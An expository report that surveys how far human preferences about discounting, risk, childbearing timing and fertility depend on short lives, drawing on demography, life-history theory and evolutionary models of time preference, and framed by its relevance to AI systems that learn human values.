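# Which human values depend on mortality and short lives

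## What it would mean for a value to depend on a short life

Everyone dies, usually within a century, and people's preferences have formed around that fact. They discount the future, decide when to have children, accept some dangers and refuse others, and often care about what will outlast them. Biologists, economists, psychologists and philosophers have asked how far such preferences depend on life being short, and which would change if people lived much longer. This matters for AI systems meant to act on human values, because they learn from the choices of people who all expect to die within decades. A system that served much longer-lived people, or tried to work out what today's people would want on reflection, would have to distinguish what people value from what they accept only because their lives are short.

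If a woman of 30 learned, on good evidence, that she would not age, she could still die from an accident, infection or violence, but some of her plans would immediately be out of date. She would no longer need to save for a retirement forced on her by an ageing body, or rule out medical school because the training would take too many of her working years. If her fertility also lasted, she would no longer face a deadline for having children. Other things about her would stay the same. She would still feel sick at the edge of a cliff. If she grew up somewhere dangerous and learnt to take what was on offer before it vanished, the news would not undo that habit. She would also still like the sea, because her liking for it never had anything to do with dying.

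### Four ways to depend on mortality

Her pension contributions show *reasoned dependence*. She based them on how long she expected to live, and she would change them if that expectation changed. She would do so even if the new expectation were wrong, and would change them back when she found out. Across a whole population, preferences of this kind should change as fast as news about lifespans spreads, even before death rates change.

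*Calibrated dependence* works through cues of danger, which a person picks up in childhood or later, often without forming a view of her own prospects. The anthropologist Michael Gurven reports in *Human Survival and Life History in Evolutionary Perspective* that people in modern societies who face uncertain futures tend to discount the future more, start sex and childbearing earlier, take more risks and put less into schooling and health. If danger causes this, the doctor's letter should make little difference. The preference would shift over years, as funerals and violence nearby grew rarer, or only in the next generation if childhood had fixed it. But danger may not be the cause, since people who face more of it usually have less money and schooling too. In a later survey, *Life History*, Gurven reports that women across 183 countries have fewer children where people live longer, but that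 adjusting for national income, schooling, maternal deaths and inequality removes 76% of the association.

*Inherited dependence* is far slower. Natural selection fixed the preference under past death rates, and the preference would persist for generations after those rates changed. Dread of heights is plausibly one such preference, and a built-in rate of impatience may be another. The anthropologist Alan Rogers derived such a rate from the length of human generations and the speed of population growth. Death affects his formula only through those two quantities. Gurven and Davison (2019), in *Periodic catastrophes over human evolutionary history*, put the rate at roughly 2% a year for a population that neither grows nor shrinks. Nothing the woman of 30 learns would change such a preference, and her great-grandchildren would probably have it too. Selection needs many generations, and the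 fall in death rates is recent. Burger, Baudisch and Vaupel (2012), in *Human mortality improvement in evolutionary context*, calculated that only about four of the roughly 8,000 human generations have lived through most of it. An ageless population might also replace itself slowly, which would further delay any change in the preference.

Other values make no sense, or lose their point, for a being that does not die. Courage in the face of death is the obvious candidate for this *constitutive dependence*, because someone who cannot die has no life to risk, whatever they feel about courage. It doesn't help to ask how fast such a value would change. The woman of 30 can still die, so her courage keeps its point, and she risks more by it than she did before.

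One preference can depend on mortality in several of these ways at once. A woman's wish to have children by 35 may come from an evolved desire, the ages at which women around her became mothers, and a calculation about fertility. Agelessness would remove only the calculation. So if researchers surveyed newly ageless people and found their wishes about children almost unchanged, they could not conclude that those wishes had nothing to do with mortality.

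Calling a preference an *artifact* of mortality identifies its cause but does not yet criticize it. If people dread heights because some of their ancestors' less fearful neighbours fell and died, the dread is still useful on a cliff. Anyone who thinks a value's origin counts against it needs a further argument.

### From death rates to lifespans

The *mortality hazard* is the chance of dying in a short period, such as a year, for someone alive at its start. *Life expectancy* is the average number of years left at a given age. Ageing, as demographers measure it, is a rise in hazard with age: Gurven reports that in most subsistence populations the death rate of ageing adults doubles every seven to nine years. Without that rise, the relation between hazard and lifespan is very simple. If the hazard stays at λ a year, the share of a group still alive after *t* years is

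S(t) = e^(−λt)

and the mean number of further years is 1/λ. A constant hazard of 1% a year gives a mean of 100 further years, and 0.05% gives 2,000. The median is lower, at (ln 2)/λ, because a few very long lives pull the mean up. For these two hazards it comes to about 69 years and 1,390 years.

Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues applied this formula to Swiss life tables in *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan* (2026). They held the hazard at its level for 30-year-olds and got a median of 1,759 further years, which implies a hazard of about 0.04% a year and a mean of more than 2,500 years. The result depends heavily on the age chosen. Holding the hazard at its level for 8-year-olds, the age when Swiss children are safest, gives a median of 10,395 years, while holding it at its level for 110-year-olds gives a median of one more year.

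These are *ageless* lives, and they still end. At the Swiss rate, the woman of 30 has about a 2% chance of living another 10,000 years. An *immortal* life cannot end, which requires the risk of death to be exactly zero for ever, and stopping ageing does not achieve that. The two are easy to confuse. A worry about what a person would do with infinite time concerns immortality, and it needs adapting before it applies to someone who can expect another 2,500 years but could die in a road accident tomorrow. Much longer lives need not be ageless. When Efimov and colleagues modelled people cured of every kind of ageing except the build-up of DNA mutations in their body cells, the median lifespan was between 146 and 194 years.

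### Discounting and the two senses of risk

The *discount rate* is the yearly rate at which a person gives less weight to a later reward, for whatever reason. Someone who treats $105 in a year as equal to $100 today discounts at 5%. She may be allowing for the chance that she dies or that the payment never comes. She may also face a *waiting cost*, the loss from not having the money in the meantime, even if it is certain to arrive. Or she may expect to be richer next year and to need the money less. *Pure time preference* is whatever discounting remains after removing all of these reasons.

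For a young adult in a rich country, the risk of death explains very little of the discount over short delays. At 0.04% a year, it accounts for about four cents of the extra five dollars. Learning that she will not age therefore barely changes the reasons the woman of 30 has to prefer money now to money next year. It gives her much more reason to value things sixty years away, because without aging she has a 98% chance of being alive at 90, when an ordinary life is near its end or already over.

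The word "risk" also has two meanings that need to be separated. Winterhalder, Lu and Tucker (1999), in *Risk-sensitive adaptive tactics*, follow economists in defining risk as unpredictable variation in the outcome of a behaviour, and reserve "hazard" for sources of harm. Accepting uncertain payoffs, as in a lottery, is *variance risk*, while accepting a chance of injury or death is *hazardous risk*.

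More variance can mean less danger. Suppose a small bird in winter needs ten units of food by nightfall to survive until morning. One patch reliably yields eight units, and another yields four or twelve with equal odds. Both patches average eight units, but the bird will starve if it takes the steady one and has an even chance of surviving if it gambles. If the steady patch yielded eleven units and the other seven or fifteen, the bird should choose the steady one. Winterhalder and colleagues draw the general rule from an S-shaped value curve, in which extra food is worth more and more to an animal that is badly short of it, and less and less to one that has plenty.

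A person's willingness to play the lottery is therefore poor evidence of her willingness to climb without a rope. A longer life could make her more willing to take financial risks but less willing to take physical ones, since an ageless woman would have more years to recover from a bad investment and more years to lose in a fatal fall.

### How long ancestors lived

Life expectancy at birth is an average over all births. Burger and colleagues put it at about 31 years for hunter-gatherers, with a range of 21 to 37 across groups. Some groups are near the bottom of that range. *Alcohol consumption, life history and extinction risk among Raute hunter–gatherers from Nepal* reports 27.6 years for women and 21.1 for men. People misread this average as the age at which adults died when they suppose that human ancestors were dead at 35 and that their minds evolved to suit a life less than half as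 long as a modern one.

Gurven, drawing largely on a survey he published with Hillard Kaplan in 2007, reports that about 57% of hunter-gatherer children reach 15, and that those who do live another 37.7 years on average, to nearly 53. These survivors account for about 30 years of life expectancy at birth (57% of 52.7). The other 43%, many of whom die as infants, add only a year or two. If every child survived to 15 and adult death rates stayed the same, life expectancy at birth would be about 53.

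Adult deaths were spread over many ages rather than concentrated around 35. Many people who reached adulthood lived into their sixties or seventies, while many others died at 25 or 45, mostly of infections. A hunter-gatherer alive at 40 could expect to live another 20 to 28 years. Gurven estimates that in foraging and small farming societies up to a third of people reached 50, with another 15 to 20 years to live, and that the most common age of adult death was about 72, though under 3% of adult deaths occurred at that age.

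Earlier reconstructions from skeletons suggested much shorter lives, with life expectancies at birth of 15 to 20 years and between 2% and 9% of people reaching 50. Gurven doubts these figures because archaeologists have trouble estimating age at death from older adults' skeletons, and old people's bones survive badly in the ground. No hunter-gatherer population that demographers have studied directly has a life table like that.

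But death rates among living foragers may understate those of the past. Hill, Hurtado and Walker (*High adult mortality among Hiwi hunter-gatherers*, 2007) reconstructed births and deaths among the Hiwi of Venezuela by asking adults about every child they and their relatives had borne and dating those lives against a calendar of known events. Before peaceful contact with outsiders in 1960, Hiwi adults died at about 2.3% a year, roughly double the 1.1% to 1.3% found among the Ache of Paraguay and the Hadza and !Kung of Africa. A Hiwi ten-year-old had a 51% chance of reaching 40, against 72% to 76% in the other three groups. War and homicide caused 36% of adult deaths. Hill and colleagues argue that the Hiwi may be the better model for the Paleolithic, since states had probably suppressed much of the fighting among African foragers before demographers studied them. The argument has some force,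 but by their own count nearly half of the killing before contact was done by outsiders, chiefly ranchers taking Hiwi land, a threat that Paleolithic foragers did not face.

Gurven and Davison raise the same doubt using population growth. Today's foragers living under traditional conditions typically increase by more than 1% a year. Ancestral populations cannot have kept up that rate, because a hundred people growing at 1% would become 7.5 billion in under two thousand years. If births stayed the same, death rates in the average hunter-gatherer group would have to be about 1.4 times those observed to stop the growth, which would lower life expectancy at birth from about 30 years to 21.5. Gurven and Davison think it more realistic that births or deaths were somewhat less favourable in ordinary years and that catastrophes also limited growth. They also suggest, without testing it, that a history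 of population crashes might have made people more impatient even in times of plenty.

### Which short life could have shaped adult values

Child deaths account for most of the low average lifespan, but adults have already survived childhood, so these deaths affect them as parents. If they shaped human values, the effect should appear in how many children people want, and perhaps in how people grieve.

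An adult forager had a 1% to 1.5% chance of dying each year, and perhaps 2% or more where people fought a great deal. *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis*, a 2026 simulation study, quotes Gurven and Kaplan's finding that the rate stays essentially constant from the end of childhood to about 40 and then climbs steadily. Burger and colleagues calculate that a 30-year-old forager had the same chance of dying within the year as a 72-year-old Japanese person has now. Biologists have long argued that such a high death rate favours growing up fast and having children early, although this prediction holds only under particular assumptions.

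Ageing set the other limit. Gurven notes that few foragers could do heavy work in their seventies. But ageing was only part of what shortened their lives. If a 15-year-old forager's yearly risk of death stayed at 1.3%, she would live another 77 years on average, about twice the 38 she could expect while ageing. At the Hiwi rate, she would live another 43 years instead of 31. An ageless hunter-gatherer would have lived about as long as a modern European who ages normally. By contrast, ageing is almost the only reason the Swiss woman of 30 can expect about fifty more years rather than 2,500.

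Selection could act on both limits, but it acted more weakly on the later one. Davison and Gurven (2021), in *Human uniqueness?*, found that 33% of hunter-gatherers survived to the end of the fertile years, compared with 10% of chimpanzees. A preference that was useful only at age 70 benefited few people, and it could spread only through men who still fathered children or through old people who helped their kin.

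Rich countries have since changed the two limits by very different amounts. The hazard at 30 has fallen about thirtyfold, from the forager rate to the Swiss rate, while the most common age of adult death has risen by little more than a decade. So if a preference depends on adult hazard through belief or cues, it should already have shifted over the past century or so. If some form of impatience turns out to be as strong in Zurich as it was among the Hiwi, then either selection built it in or adult hazard was never the explanation. The same test isn't possible for preferences that depend on old age, such as how long to train for a career or whether to start another at 60, because no population has yet lived without ageing. The nearest available evidence comes from people whose beliefs about their own remaining time differ or change.

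## Do high death rates favour living fast and having children early?

In the simplest case, a higher death rate does not favour early births. Many psychologists assume that it does, and mathematical biologists have objected to this assumption since the 1970s. The assumption seems plausible because a forager of 30 was far more likely to die within the year than a Swiss woman of the same age is now. That seems a good reason to have children soon, and selection seems likely to have favoured some haste in people who lived that way for thousands of generations.

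Life-history theory starts from the fact that an animal has limited time and energy, and whatever it uses to grow or repair its body it cannot use for offspring. A female who waits to breed can grow larger and raise more young when she starts, but she may die first. Biologists call this the trade-off between current and future reproduction. She also faces a trade-off between the quantity and quality of her offspring, because having more of them leaves less for each.

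In 1957 the biologist George Williams proposed that adult death rates determine how long a body is worth maintaining. If a predator will probably kill a mouse within the year, the mouse gains little from a body that could last ten years, and selection should favour mice that wear out early. Moorad, Promislow and Silvertown point out in *Evolutionary Ecology of Senescence and a Reassessment of Williams' 'Extrinsic Mortality' Hypothesis* (2019) that Williams did not use a mathematical model, and that he thought deaths before adulthood made no difference. Later biologists restated his idea as a claim about *extrinsic mortality*, and others extended it from ageing to the whole pace of life, including the age at first birth. The idea seems to fit naturalists' observations that birds and bats live much longer than ground-living animals of the same size, and that poisonous animals outlive harmless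 ones.

In the strict sense, extrinsic deaths are those that an animal cannot prevent and that occur at the same rate at every age. Williams's idea fails for such deaths, at least while a population can grow without limit.

### Why extra deaths can change nothing

The Euler–Lotka equation connects births and deaths at each age to the growth of a population:

Σ e^(−ra) l(a) b(a) = 1

Here l(a) is the share of newborn girls who survive to age *a*, b(a) is the average number of daughters a woman has at that age, and *r* is the yearly growth rate. The term e^(−ra) gives later births less weight, because a daughter born after the population has doubled makes up half as large a share of it as one born before. The number of daughters a newborn girl can expect to have at each age, weighted this way and added up over all ages, equals one. The growth rate is the value of *r* that makes this true. When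 nothing limits growth, the type with the highest *r* eventually makes up almost the whole population.

Now add a constant hazard *d* at every age. Fewer girls reach each age, so l(a) shrinks to l(a)e^(−da). The population also grows more slowly, at r − d, so later births lose less of their value. The weight on a birth at age *a* becomes

e^(−(r−d)a) × l(a)e^(−da) = e^(−ra) l(a)

which is what it was before. The two effects cancel at every age, however large *d* is.

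Suppose some women have two daughters at 20, while others wait until 30 and have 2.5 on average because they are better established by then. Everyone has the same risk of dying each year from birth onward, either 1% or 3%.

| Yearly hazard | Expected daughters per newborn girl, early type | Expected daughters per newborn girl, late type | Yearly growth, early type | Yearly growth, late type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
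| 1% | 1.64 | 1.85 | 2.47% | 2.05% |
| 3% | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.47% | 0.05% |

The early type grows faster by 0.41 percentage points a year whether the annual death rate is 1% or 3%, so if the two types start out equal in number, the early one is about 50% more numerous after a century in both cases. Counting only daughters would support Williams, because waiting produces more of them at 1%, but at 3% so many women die between 20 and 30 that the early type produces more. The extra deaths cut a girl's chance of reaching 30 from 74% to 41%. But they also slow the growth of a population of early mothers over those thirty years, from more than doubling to only 15%. A daughter born at the end of that time is therefore a much larger share of the population, which offsets her mother's lower chance of surviving to have her.

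De Vries, Galipaud and Kokko (2023), in *Extrinsic mortality and senescence*, get the same result for ageing, using imaginary bats and mice that have five young each time they breed. A mouse has a 20% chance of surviving to each breeding season and a bat has 60%. Ageing slowly enough to breed for a second season raises the population's yearly growth factor by 17% in both species, even though it raises a mouse's expected number of young by 20% and a bat's by 60%. The effect is the same because bats multiply three times as fast, so a bat's second litter joins a population that has grown much more since the first.

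Moorad and colleagues show that the cancellation holds for any trait, as long as the extra deaths don't change the trait or the number of births at each age. They offer another explanation for the long lives of bats and poisonous animals. Flight and poison may protect adults more than young, and a danger that differs by age does change selection.

### What crowding does

No population can keep growing at 2.47% a year, and whether Williams was right depends on what stops the growth. André and Rousset (2020), in *Does extrinsic mortality accelerate the pace of life?*, agree that the usual intuition is wrong. They find that extrinsic deaths can still affect the pace of life, but through competition that intensifies as a population gets denser, not because the deaths leave little time to reproduce.

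For the women in the table, suppose that crowding kills the same share of newborns whoever their mothers are. Once the population stops growing, a late birth counts as much as an early one, so the type with more expected daughters wins. The late type wins at a hazard of 1% and the early type at 3%, as Williams would have expected.

Suppose instead that crowding kills people of all ages at the same rate. A population of early mothers then grows until accidents, predators and crowding together kill 3.47% of people a year. If accidents and predators kill 1%, crowding kills 2.47%, and if they kill 3%, crowding kills 0.47%. A girl's chance of reaching 30 is the same in both cases, so the extra deaths from accidents and predators make no difference and the early type still wins.

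The prediction can even reverse. If crowding mainly kills older adults, extra deaths at every age thin the population, so the remaining older adults are less likely to die from crowding and a body built to last becomes more useful.

De Vries and colleagues simulated ten ways of limiting a population. In each, animals that never aged competed with animals that aged but bred faster, and the simulation measured how many young the ageless type needed to win. In three versions, crowding killed all ages alike, through sudden culls of 90%, culls that became more likely as numbers rose, or steady pressure, and the background death rate had no effect on the outcome. In three others, crowding killed adults and spared the young, and a higher background death rate helped the ageless type. In the remaining four, crowding cut births or kept the young from finding a territory, and a higher background death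 rate helped the fast breeders.

The evidence from real animals is mixed too. Opossums on an island with few predators age more slowly than opossums on the mainland, which fits Williams's prediction, but guppies that face more predators age more slowly than those that face fewer, which contradicts it. De Vries and colleagues note that patterns like the one Williams predicted are common across species, and suggest this may be because crowding usually harms the young most.

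It isn't clear which version best describes the human past. Ellis and Kramer (*The two-tiered life history model*, 2025) report that in small-scale societies more children die where people live more densely, which would put humans among the cases where Williams's prediction holds. But Gurven and Davison suggested that catastrophes did much to limit ancestral populations. If those catastrophes struck all ages about equally, the version with sudden culls fits best, and in that version background deaths make no difference.

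Theorists still disagree about how to describe these effects. Moorad and colleagues deny that crowding makes Williams right, since it matters only where it affects some ages more than others. Dańko, Burger and colleagues (2018) argue in *Extrinsic mortality can shape life-history traits, including senescence* that the cancellation holds only under a narrow range of ecological conditions. These two claims are compatible. High death rates may well have favoured early births in human ancestors, but whether they did depends on what kept the population down.

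### Dangers that effort can and cannot reduce

Many researchers who study people use "extrinsic" more loosely. Ellis, Reid and Kramer (2025), in *Two tiers, not one*, count a danger as extrinsic when people can't reduce it much without unreasonable sacrifice. They say that high extrinsic mortality, defined this way, does favour a faster life.

The reason is that the best use of effort depends on whether it can prevent deaths. Suppose two villages each lose 2% of their adults a year to disease, but boiling the water would prevent the disease in only one of them. In that village, an hour spent gathering fuel adds years of life. In the other, where nothing prevents the disease, the hour is better spent having and raising children. The death rate is the same in both villages, so it cannot explain the difference. Jones (2025), in *Extrinsic mortality is not the same as diminishing marginal returns*,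 objects to treating the two definitions as one. The distinction also matters for longer lives, because a medical advance that lets people make themselves safer through effort gives them a reason to take more care of themselves, even before it has lowered the death rate.

### From species to individuals

Williams's prediction, even where it holds, is about how populations evolve over many generations. It does not imply that a girl who grows up seeing many people die will have children early. She would need some way of detecting the danger and responding to it, which could have evolved by natural selection only if cues in her ancestors' childhoods reliably predicted danger later on. In this report's terms, Williams offered an account of inherited dependence, and psychologists have used it to argue for calibrated dependence.

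Nettle and Frankenhuis (2020), in *Life-history theory in psychology and evolutionary biology*, conclude that the two fields now use the name "life-history theory" for different research programmes. Biologists study how selection makes populations or species diverge, and they accept a prediction when a formal model shows that the predicted trait would maximize reproductive success under stated assumptions. Psychologists mostly study why individuals differ, and place them on a continuum from "fast" to "slow" that includes patience, attitudes to risk, religiosity and optimism as well as the timing of births. Nettle and Frankenhuis found this continuum in all 20 psychology papers they sampled, but in only 2 of 20 papers on other species.

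Psychologists also disagree about what the theory predicts. Some expect a reminder of danger to change an adult's choices immediately. Others expect childhood to have fixed those choices already, and a third group expects the reminder's effect to depend on the person's childhood. Because the theory can produce all three predictions, confirming one of them gives it little support.

In a commentary on Ellis and her colleagues' article, Borgstede argued that there is no reason to assume in advance that individual development follows the same rules as evolution.

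Ellis and Kramer answer that the two tend to move in the same direction, because selection can act only on the traits that bodies actually develop, but they accept that researchers must test this assumption case by case.

### Hunger slows, danger hurries

Harsh places usually have food shortages as well as high death rates. Volk argued in 2023 that hardship therefore slows development and reproduction, because hungry children grow slowly, mature late and have fewer children of their own. Ellis and colleagues agree about hunger but think that signs of danger have a separate and often opposite effect.

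Their model has two tiers. The first is the energy people get from food and lose to work and illness, which largely governs growth and puberty. The second is signs of danger, which should bring puberty forward only in children who have enough to eat. After puberty, the two tiers have opposite effects on fertility. Hunger lowers it, while deaths in the family or neighbourhood lead people to start having children earlier, leave shorter gaps between births and have more children. Deaths have this effect mainly through behaviour, such as wanting a larger family or not using contraception. Malaria can affect fertility in both ways. Having the disease tends to make a woman less fertile, but living where it kills many children is associated with more births.

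Walker and colleagues compared 22 foraging and small farming societies in 2006. Girls had their first periods and first births earlier where adults were heavier, a sign of better food. After allowing for body size, they found that both also came about a year earlier for every 10% drop in survival to age 15. Savanna Pumé girls in Venezuela, who often go short of food and live with many parasites and infections, have their first period at 12.9 on average, compared with 12.3 in Britain in the late twentieth century. Among the Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa and two peoples of New Guinea, where malnutrition contributes heavily to deaths, the average is between 16.6 and 18.4.

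This comparison cannot show whether individuals adjust the age at which they start having children to their conditions or inherit that timing. River Pumé women belong to the same genetic population as the Savanna Pumé, eat better and lose fewer infants, yet they start having children at about the same age. Ellis and colleagues concede that natural selection acting on each population could explain the pattern even if individuals don't respond to their conditions.

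Comparisons between countries show the two opposing effects more directly. Ellis and colleagues analysed 89 countries and found that lives were shorter where resources were scarcer. Where lives were shorter, girls had their first periods later, but women had more births, including more births as teenagers. Within poorer countries, women in communities where more children die generally want or have more children, or use less contraception, even after researchers allow for income or schooling, though results from Kenya and Mozambique are mixed. Across 30 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, falling deaths among under-fives accounted for 30% of the decline in fertility in urban areas and 35% in rural areas, after adjustment for women's schooling.

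Gurven found that the link between life expectancy and fertility shrinks greatly after adjusting for income, schooling, maternal deaths and inequality, which is a reason for caution. Ellis and colleagues cite three analyses in which adjusting for national income did not weaken the link between mortality and fertility. Schooling and maternal deaths may therefore each explain much of the reduction Gurven found. But maternal deaths are a danger that women can see, so adjusting for them could remove part of mortality's effect on fertility.

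Studies of individuals measure more directly the experiences that might lead people to have children earlier or later. In German, Canadian and Finnish records from the seventeenth to the nineteenth century, children who lost a brother or sister married and had children earlier. In a study in Malawi, women went to an average of one funeral a month, and those who went to more were more likely to become pregnant afterwards. In a study of Filipino men, those who ate poorly as boys reached puberty and began having sex later, while those who lost a sibling or had an unstable father became fathers younger.

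### Births after disasters and wars

People who see more deaths also differ from their neighbours in many other ways, so the most useful evidence comes from natural disasters, which nobody chooses. Ellis and colleagues review studies of five: the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, earthquakes in Gujarat, Pakistan and Haiti, and Hurricane Mitch in Nicaragua. Each study compared the change in births or pregnancies in affected communities with the change in nearby communities that were unharmed or less badly hit. In all five, fertility rose more in the harder-hit communities, although children there also grew less well. Some parents were replacing children they had lost. The studies of the tsunami and the Pakistan earthquake could distinguish this from a wider increase among parents who feared losing a child, and they found evidence of both.

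Exposure to war is also associated with having more children. Girls in sub-Saharan Africa who lived through a war in their first ten years later had an average of 0.26 more children than girls who had not, after adjustment for socioeconomic differences. During Nepal's civil war of 1996 to 2006, children in affected villages were shorter for their age than children elsewhere, and women in those villages had more births.

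One study compared young Finnish women who joined a paramilitary organization during the Second World War with their sisters who did not. Volunteers might help in military hospitals or prepare the dead for burial. They went on to have their first child earlier than their sisters, with shorter gaps between births and more children in all. Comparing sisters removes differences between families, such as wealth, but not whatever differences led one sister to volunteer and the other not to.

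The disaster studies are also limited, because Ellis and colleagues left out slow disasters such as droughts. Births fell after the Irish crop failures of the 1840s and after several African droughts, which they attribute to hunger. They give the same explanation for a village in Dominica, where women had more children, and had them earlier, when infant deaths were moderately high, but not when they were extreme, as in 1950, when 72% of infants died. This is plausible, but it makes the model hard to refute, because a rise in births counts as a response to danger and a fall as a response to hunger. A fair test has to measure hunger and danger separately before anyone looks at the births.

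### Grief, genes and whose deaths matter

The article drew responses from 53 commentators, most of them favourable. Smith-Greenaway, who led the Malawi study, raised the objection that matters most for human values. She argued that bereavement may leave women less able to avoid pregnancy, without making them want children more. Her results fit this well, because funerals predicted unintended pregnancies in particular. If she is right, some of the extra births are not evidence of what women want. Ellis and Kramer reply that grief cannot easily explain effects that appear years after a childhood loss, or effects of deaths among near-strangers in the same district. Surveys in which women say they want more children also suggest that grief is not the whole explanation.

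Kuzawa, Rosenbaum and Gettler proposed a simpler explanation, that energy drives growth and puberty but not adult reproduction. Ellis and Kramer answer that this could explain why hunger and danger have different effects, but not why the effects are opposite. Figueredo and colleagues suspected that genes explain both the hardship and the early births. In reply, Ellis and Kramer cite a preindustrial Finnish population in which genetic differences accounted for only 5% of the variation in age at first birth. Among Danish twins, the genetic share of the variation in such traits rose from about zero in the oldest generations to between 40% and 59% in the youngest. Genes are therefore a more serious rival explanation in rich countries today than in the poorer societies where most of the evidence comes from.

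The commentators also disputed how deaths at different ages affect childbearing. Ellis and colleagues had tentatively proposed that child deaths lead people to have more children, and that deaths of adults in their prime lead people to start having children sooner. Jones argues from an age-structured model that selection strongly favours effort to keep infants alive, which makes it doubtful that parents should respond to child deaths by having more children and investing less in each. Ellis and Kramer reply that a strong potential for selection on infant survival does not show how much infant survival actually contributes to reproductive success. They cite Davison and Gurven's work on ten small-scale societies, in which differences in fertility contributed more than differences in child survival.

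Pepper tested the proposal by comparing countries. Countries where more children died had higher total fertility, as Ellis and colleagues had expected, but the death rate of adult women predicted neither total fertility nor early births. Three earlier studies had found large effects of adult deaths after controlling for child deaths, though they disagreed about which aspect of reproduction was affected. The link between child deaths and family size is therefore fairly secure, but it remains unsettled whether adult deaths are linked to early births, which would be closer to Williams's idea.

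### Wanting children early, late or in number

If people want large families partly because children around them die, that effect should already have mostly disappeared in rich countries, where nearly every child survives. Longer adult lives would not reduce it much further. Where many children still die, better child survival would probably change how many children people want more than any treatment for ageing would.

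Timing is different, because ageing barely affects the risk of dying during the years when most women now have children. At the Swiss rate, the woman of 30 who learns that she will not age has about a 0.4% chance of dying before 40, hardly lower than if she did age. Even if adult deaths do lead people to have children sooner, she sees no fewer deaths among people her own age. She could wait because she would no longer have a fertility deadline, so she might still want two children but have them at 60.

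Over many generations, selection could also change how people feel about waiting to have children. The Euler–Lotka cancellation requires an equal change in mortality at every age, so it does not apply to ending ageing, which mainly removes deaths at later ages. If the risk of death were 0.04% a year and the population were stable in size, a daughter born when her mother is 70 would count 98% as much towards her mother's fitness as one born when she is 25. If the population grew by 2% a year, the later daughter would count only about 40% as much. Selection against late motherhood would depend far more on how fast the population grew than on how many women died while waiting.

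## How much human impatience can death explain?

Death explains less than 1% of people's impatience when they choose between money now and money next year. It matters far more for rewards that are decades away. So the popular idea that people are impatient because life is short is mostly wrong about the short delays that experiments usually test, but may be partly right about lifetime plans.

The idea does have a serious evolutionary argument behind it, which begins with the cost of delaying a birth. Suppose a forager could put off having a daughter for a year. If adults die at 1.3% a year, she has a 1.3% chance of dying first. If the population is growing at 1% a year, a daughter born next year will also make up a slightly smaller share of it. Waiting therefore costs her about 2.3%, and selection favours it only if it brings at least 2.3% more daughters. Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The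 Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, derive the general rule for risks that strike people independently:

evolved discount rate = population growth rate + death rate

On their account, selection gave people tastes for food, shelter and status, and shaped how impatient people are for these things according to the effect on births. They do not assume that people count future descendants when deciding whether to save. Working out impatience for food from the effect on births is simple only if the number of children people have at a given age depends mainly on what they consume at that age.

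A higher death rate doesn't necessarily make people more impatient, even though the rule includes the death rate. In a population that is free to grow, extra deaths slow growth by as much as they raise the death rate, so the discount rate stays the same. Extra deaths cancel out for the timing of births too. If crowding holds growth at zero by cutting births, the discount rate equals the death rate and rises with it.

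Even ancestral death rates are too low to explain how impatient people are today. Robson and Samuelson take those rates to be 1% a year for ten-year-olds and 4% for sixty-year-olds, with population growth near zero over two million years. They compare these figures with estimates of today's discount rates, which run as high as 12% to 20% a year.

### Where the figure of 2% comes from

The best-known estimate of an evolved discount rate, about 2% a year, owes almost nothing to death. Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), imagines a mother who can use a resource to improve her own chance of survival or invest it for her daughter. The daughter will receive the proceeds a generation later, when she is as old as her mother is now. At the same age, the two women can expect to have equally many children still to come. But the daughter shares only half of her mother's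 genes, so the benefit has to double during the delay to be worth as much to the mother's genes. Population growth raises the required return further. If *T* is the length of a generation, ρ the growth rate of the population and *i* the yearly return that makes the two options equal, then

e^(iT) = 2e^(ρT), so i = (ln 2)/T + ρ

With a generation of 28.9 years, as in Taiwan in 1906, and no population growth, the result is 2.4% a year.

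Rogers also calculated how people of different ages should discount a benefit that might go to them or to a descendant, whichever would gain more from it in evolutionary terms. A 20-year-old woman should discount at 5.9% a year for the first five years, 5.0% for the next five, and only about 1% after that. A benefit that arrives when she is 40 should therefore be worth about half as much to her as the same benefit now, mainly because most of her childbearing years will be over by then. The discount rates hardly differed between a population with a life expectancy of 20 years and one with a life expectancy of 80. Rogers had assumed that neither population was growing, so the one with more deaths also had more births, and the two effects almost cancelled.

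In a comment with the same title as Rogers's paper, *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, Robson and Szentes (2008) showed that the 2% does not follow. Rogers's equation holds only if mothers make this kind of investment and stop at the point where a little more or less would make no difference. In a simple example with three ages of parenthood, Robson and Szentes found that mothers should invest in their daughters, but that the help should arrive when a daughter is younger than her mother is now. Mothers therefore make no investments of the kind Rogers described, so those investments cannot set the rate of return.

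No single interest rate satisfies mothers who give birth at different ages. A 20-year-old mother might save for 20 years to help her newborn daughter when the daughter turns 20, and a 30-year-old mother might save for 30 years to help hers at 30. The money would have to double in both cases, which takes a return of 3.5% a year over 20 years but only 2.3% over 30. Robson and Szentes also object that Rogers treats all children as having the same prospects, although those who receive more from their parents are more likely to survive. They agree that relatedness between parents and children affects how selection shapes patience, but they find no reason to expect 2% or any other particular rate.

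The 2% that Gurven and Davison use for ancestral populations is a weak estimate. Even if it were right, it would not show that people evolved to be impatient because their ancestors died young.

### Disasters that strike everyone

Shared risks explain part of the gap between ancestral death rates and modern discount rates. The simple rule assumes that one person's risk of dying is independent of everyone else's, but droughts and epidemics kill many people at once.

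Suppose that in ordinary years a population grows by 1% and 1.5% of its members die. About once a century, a disaster kills 63% of people of every age. This wipes out a century of growth, so the population does not grow in the long run. The disasters raise the average death rate to about 2.1% a year, and the simple rule would give a discount rate of 2.1%. But Robson and Samuelson's model gives 2.5%, the sum of growth and deaths in ordinary years. A disaster that kills the same share of every age group gives no advantage to people who had children early or to those who waited, so it does not change which of them selection favors.

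This supports Gurven and Davison's untested suggestion that population crashes made people more impatient, but the effect is small. Robson and Samuelson note that today's forager populations often grow by more than 2% a year. Adding an adult death rate of 1% to 1.5% gives an evolved discount rate of 3% to 4%. For the discount rate to reach 20%, a population would have to grow by more than 18% a year between disasters, which no human population could do.

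### When nobody knows the hazard

People discount a reward more steeply for a year's delay that starts now than for one that starts a decade from now. Wang, Rieger and Hens found this pattern, called hyperbolic discounting, in all 53 countries they surveyed (*How time preferences differ*, 2016). A constant, known hazard, such as a fixed yearly risk of death, cannot produce it, because it reduces a reward's value by the same proportion every year. In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou showed that hyperbolic discounting can arise when the hazard's rate is unknown.

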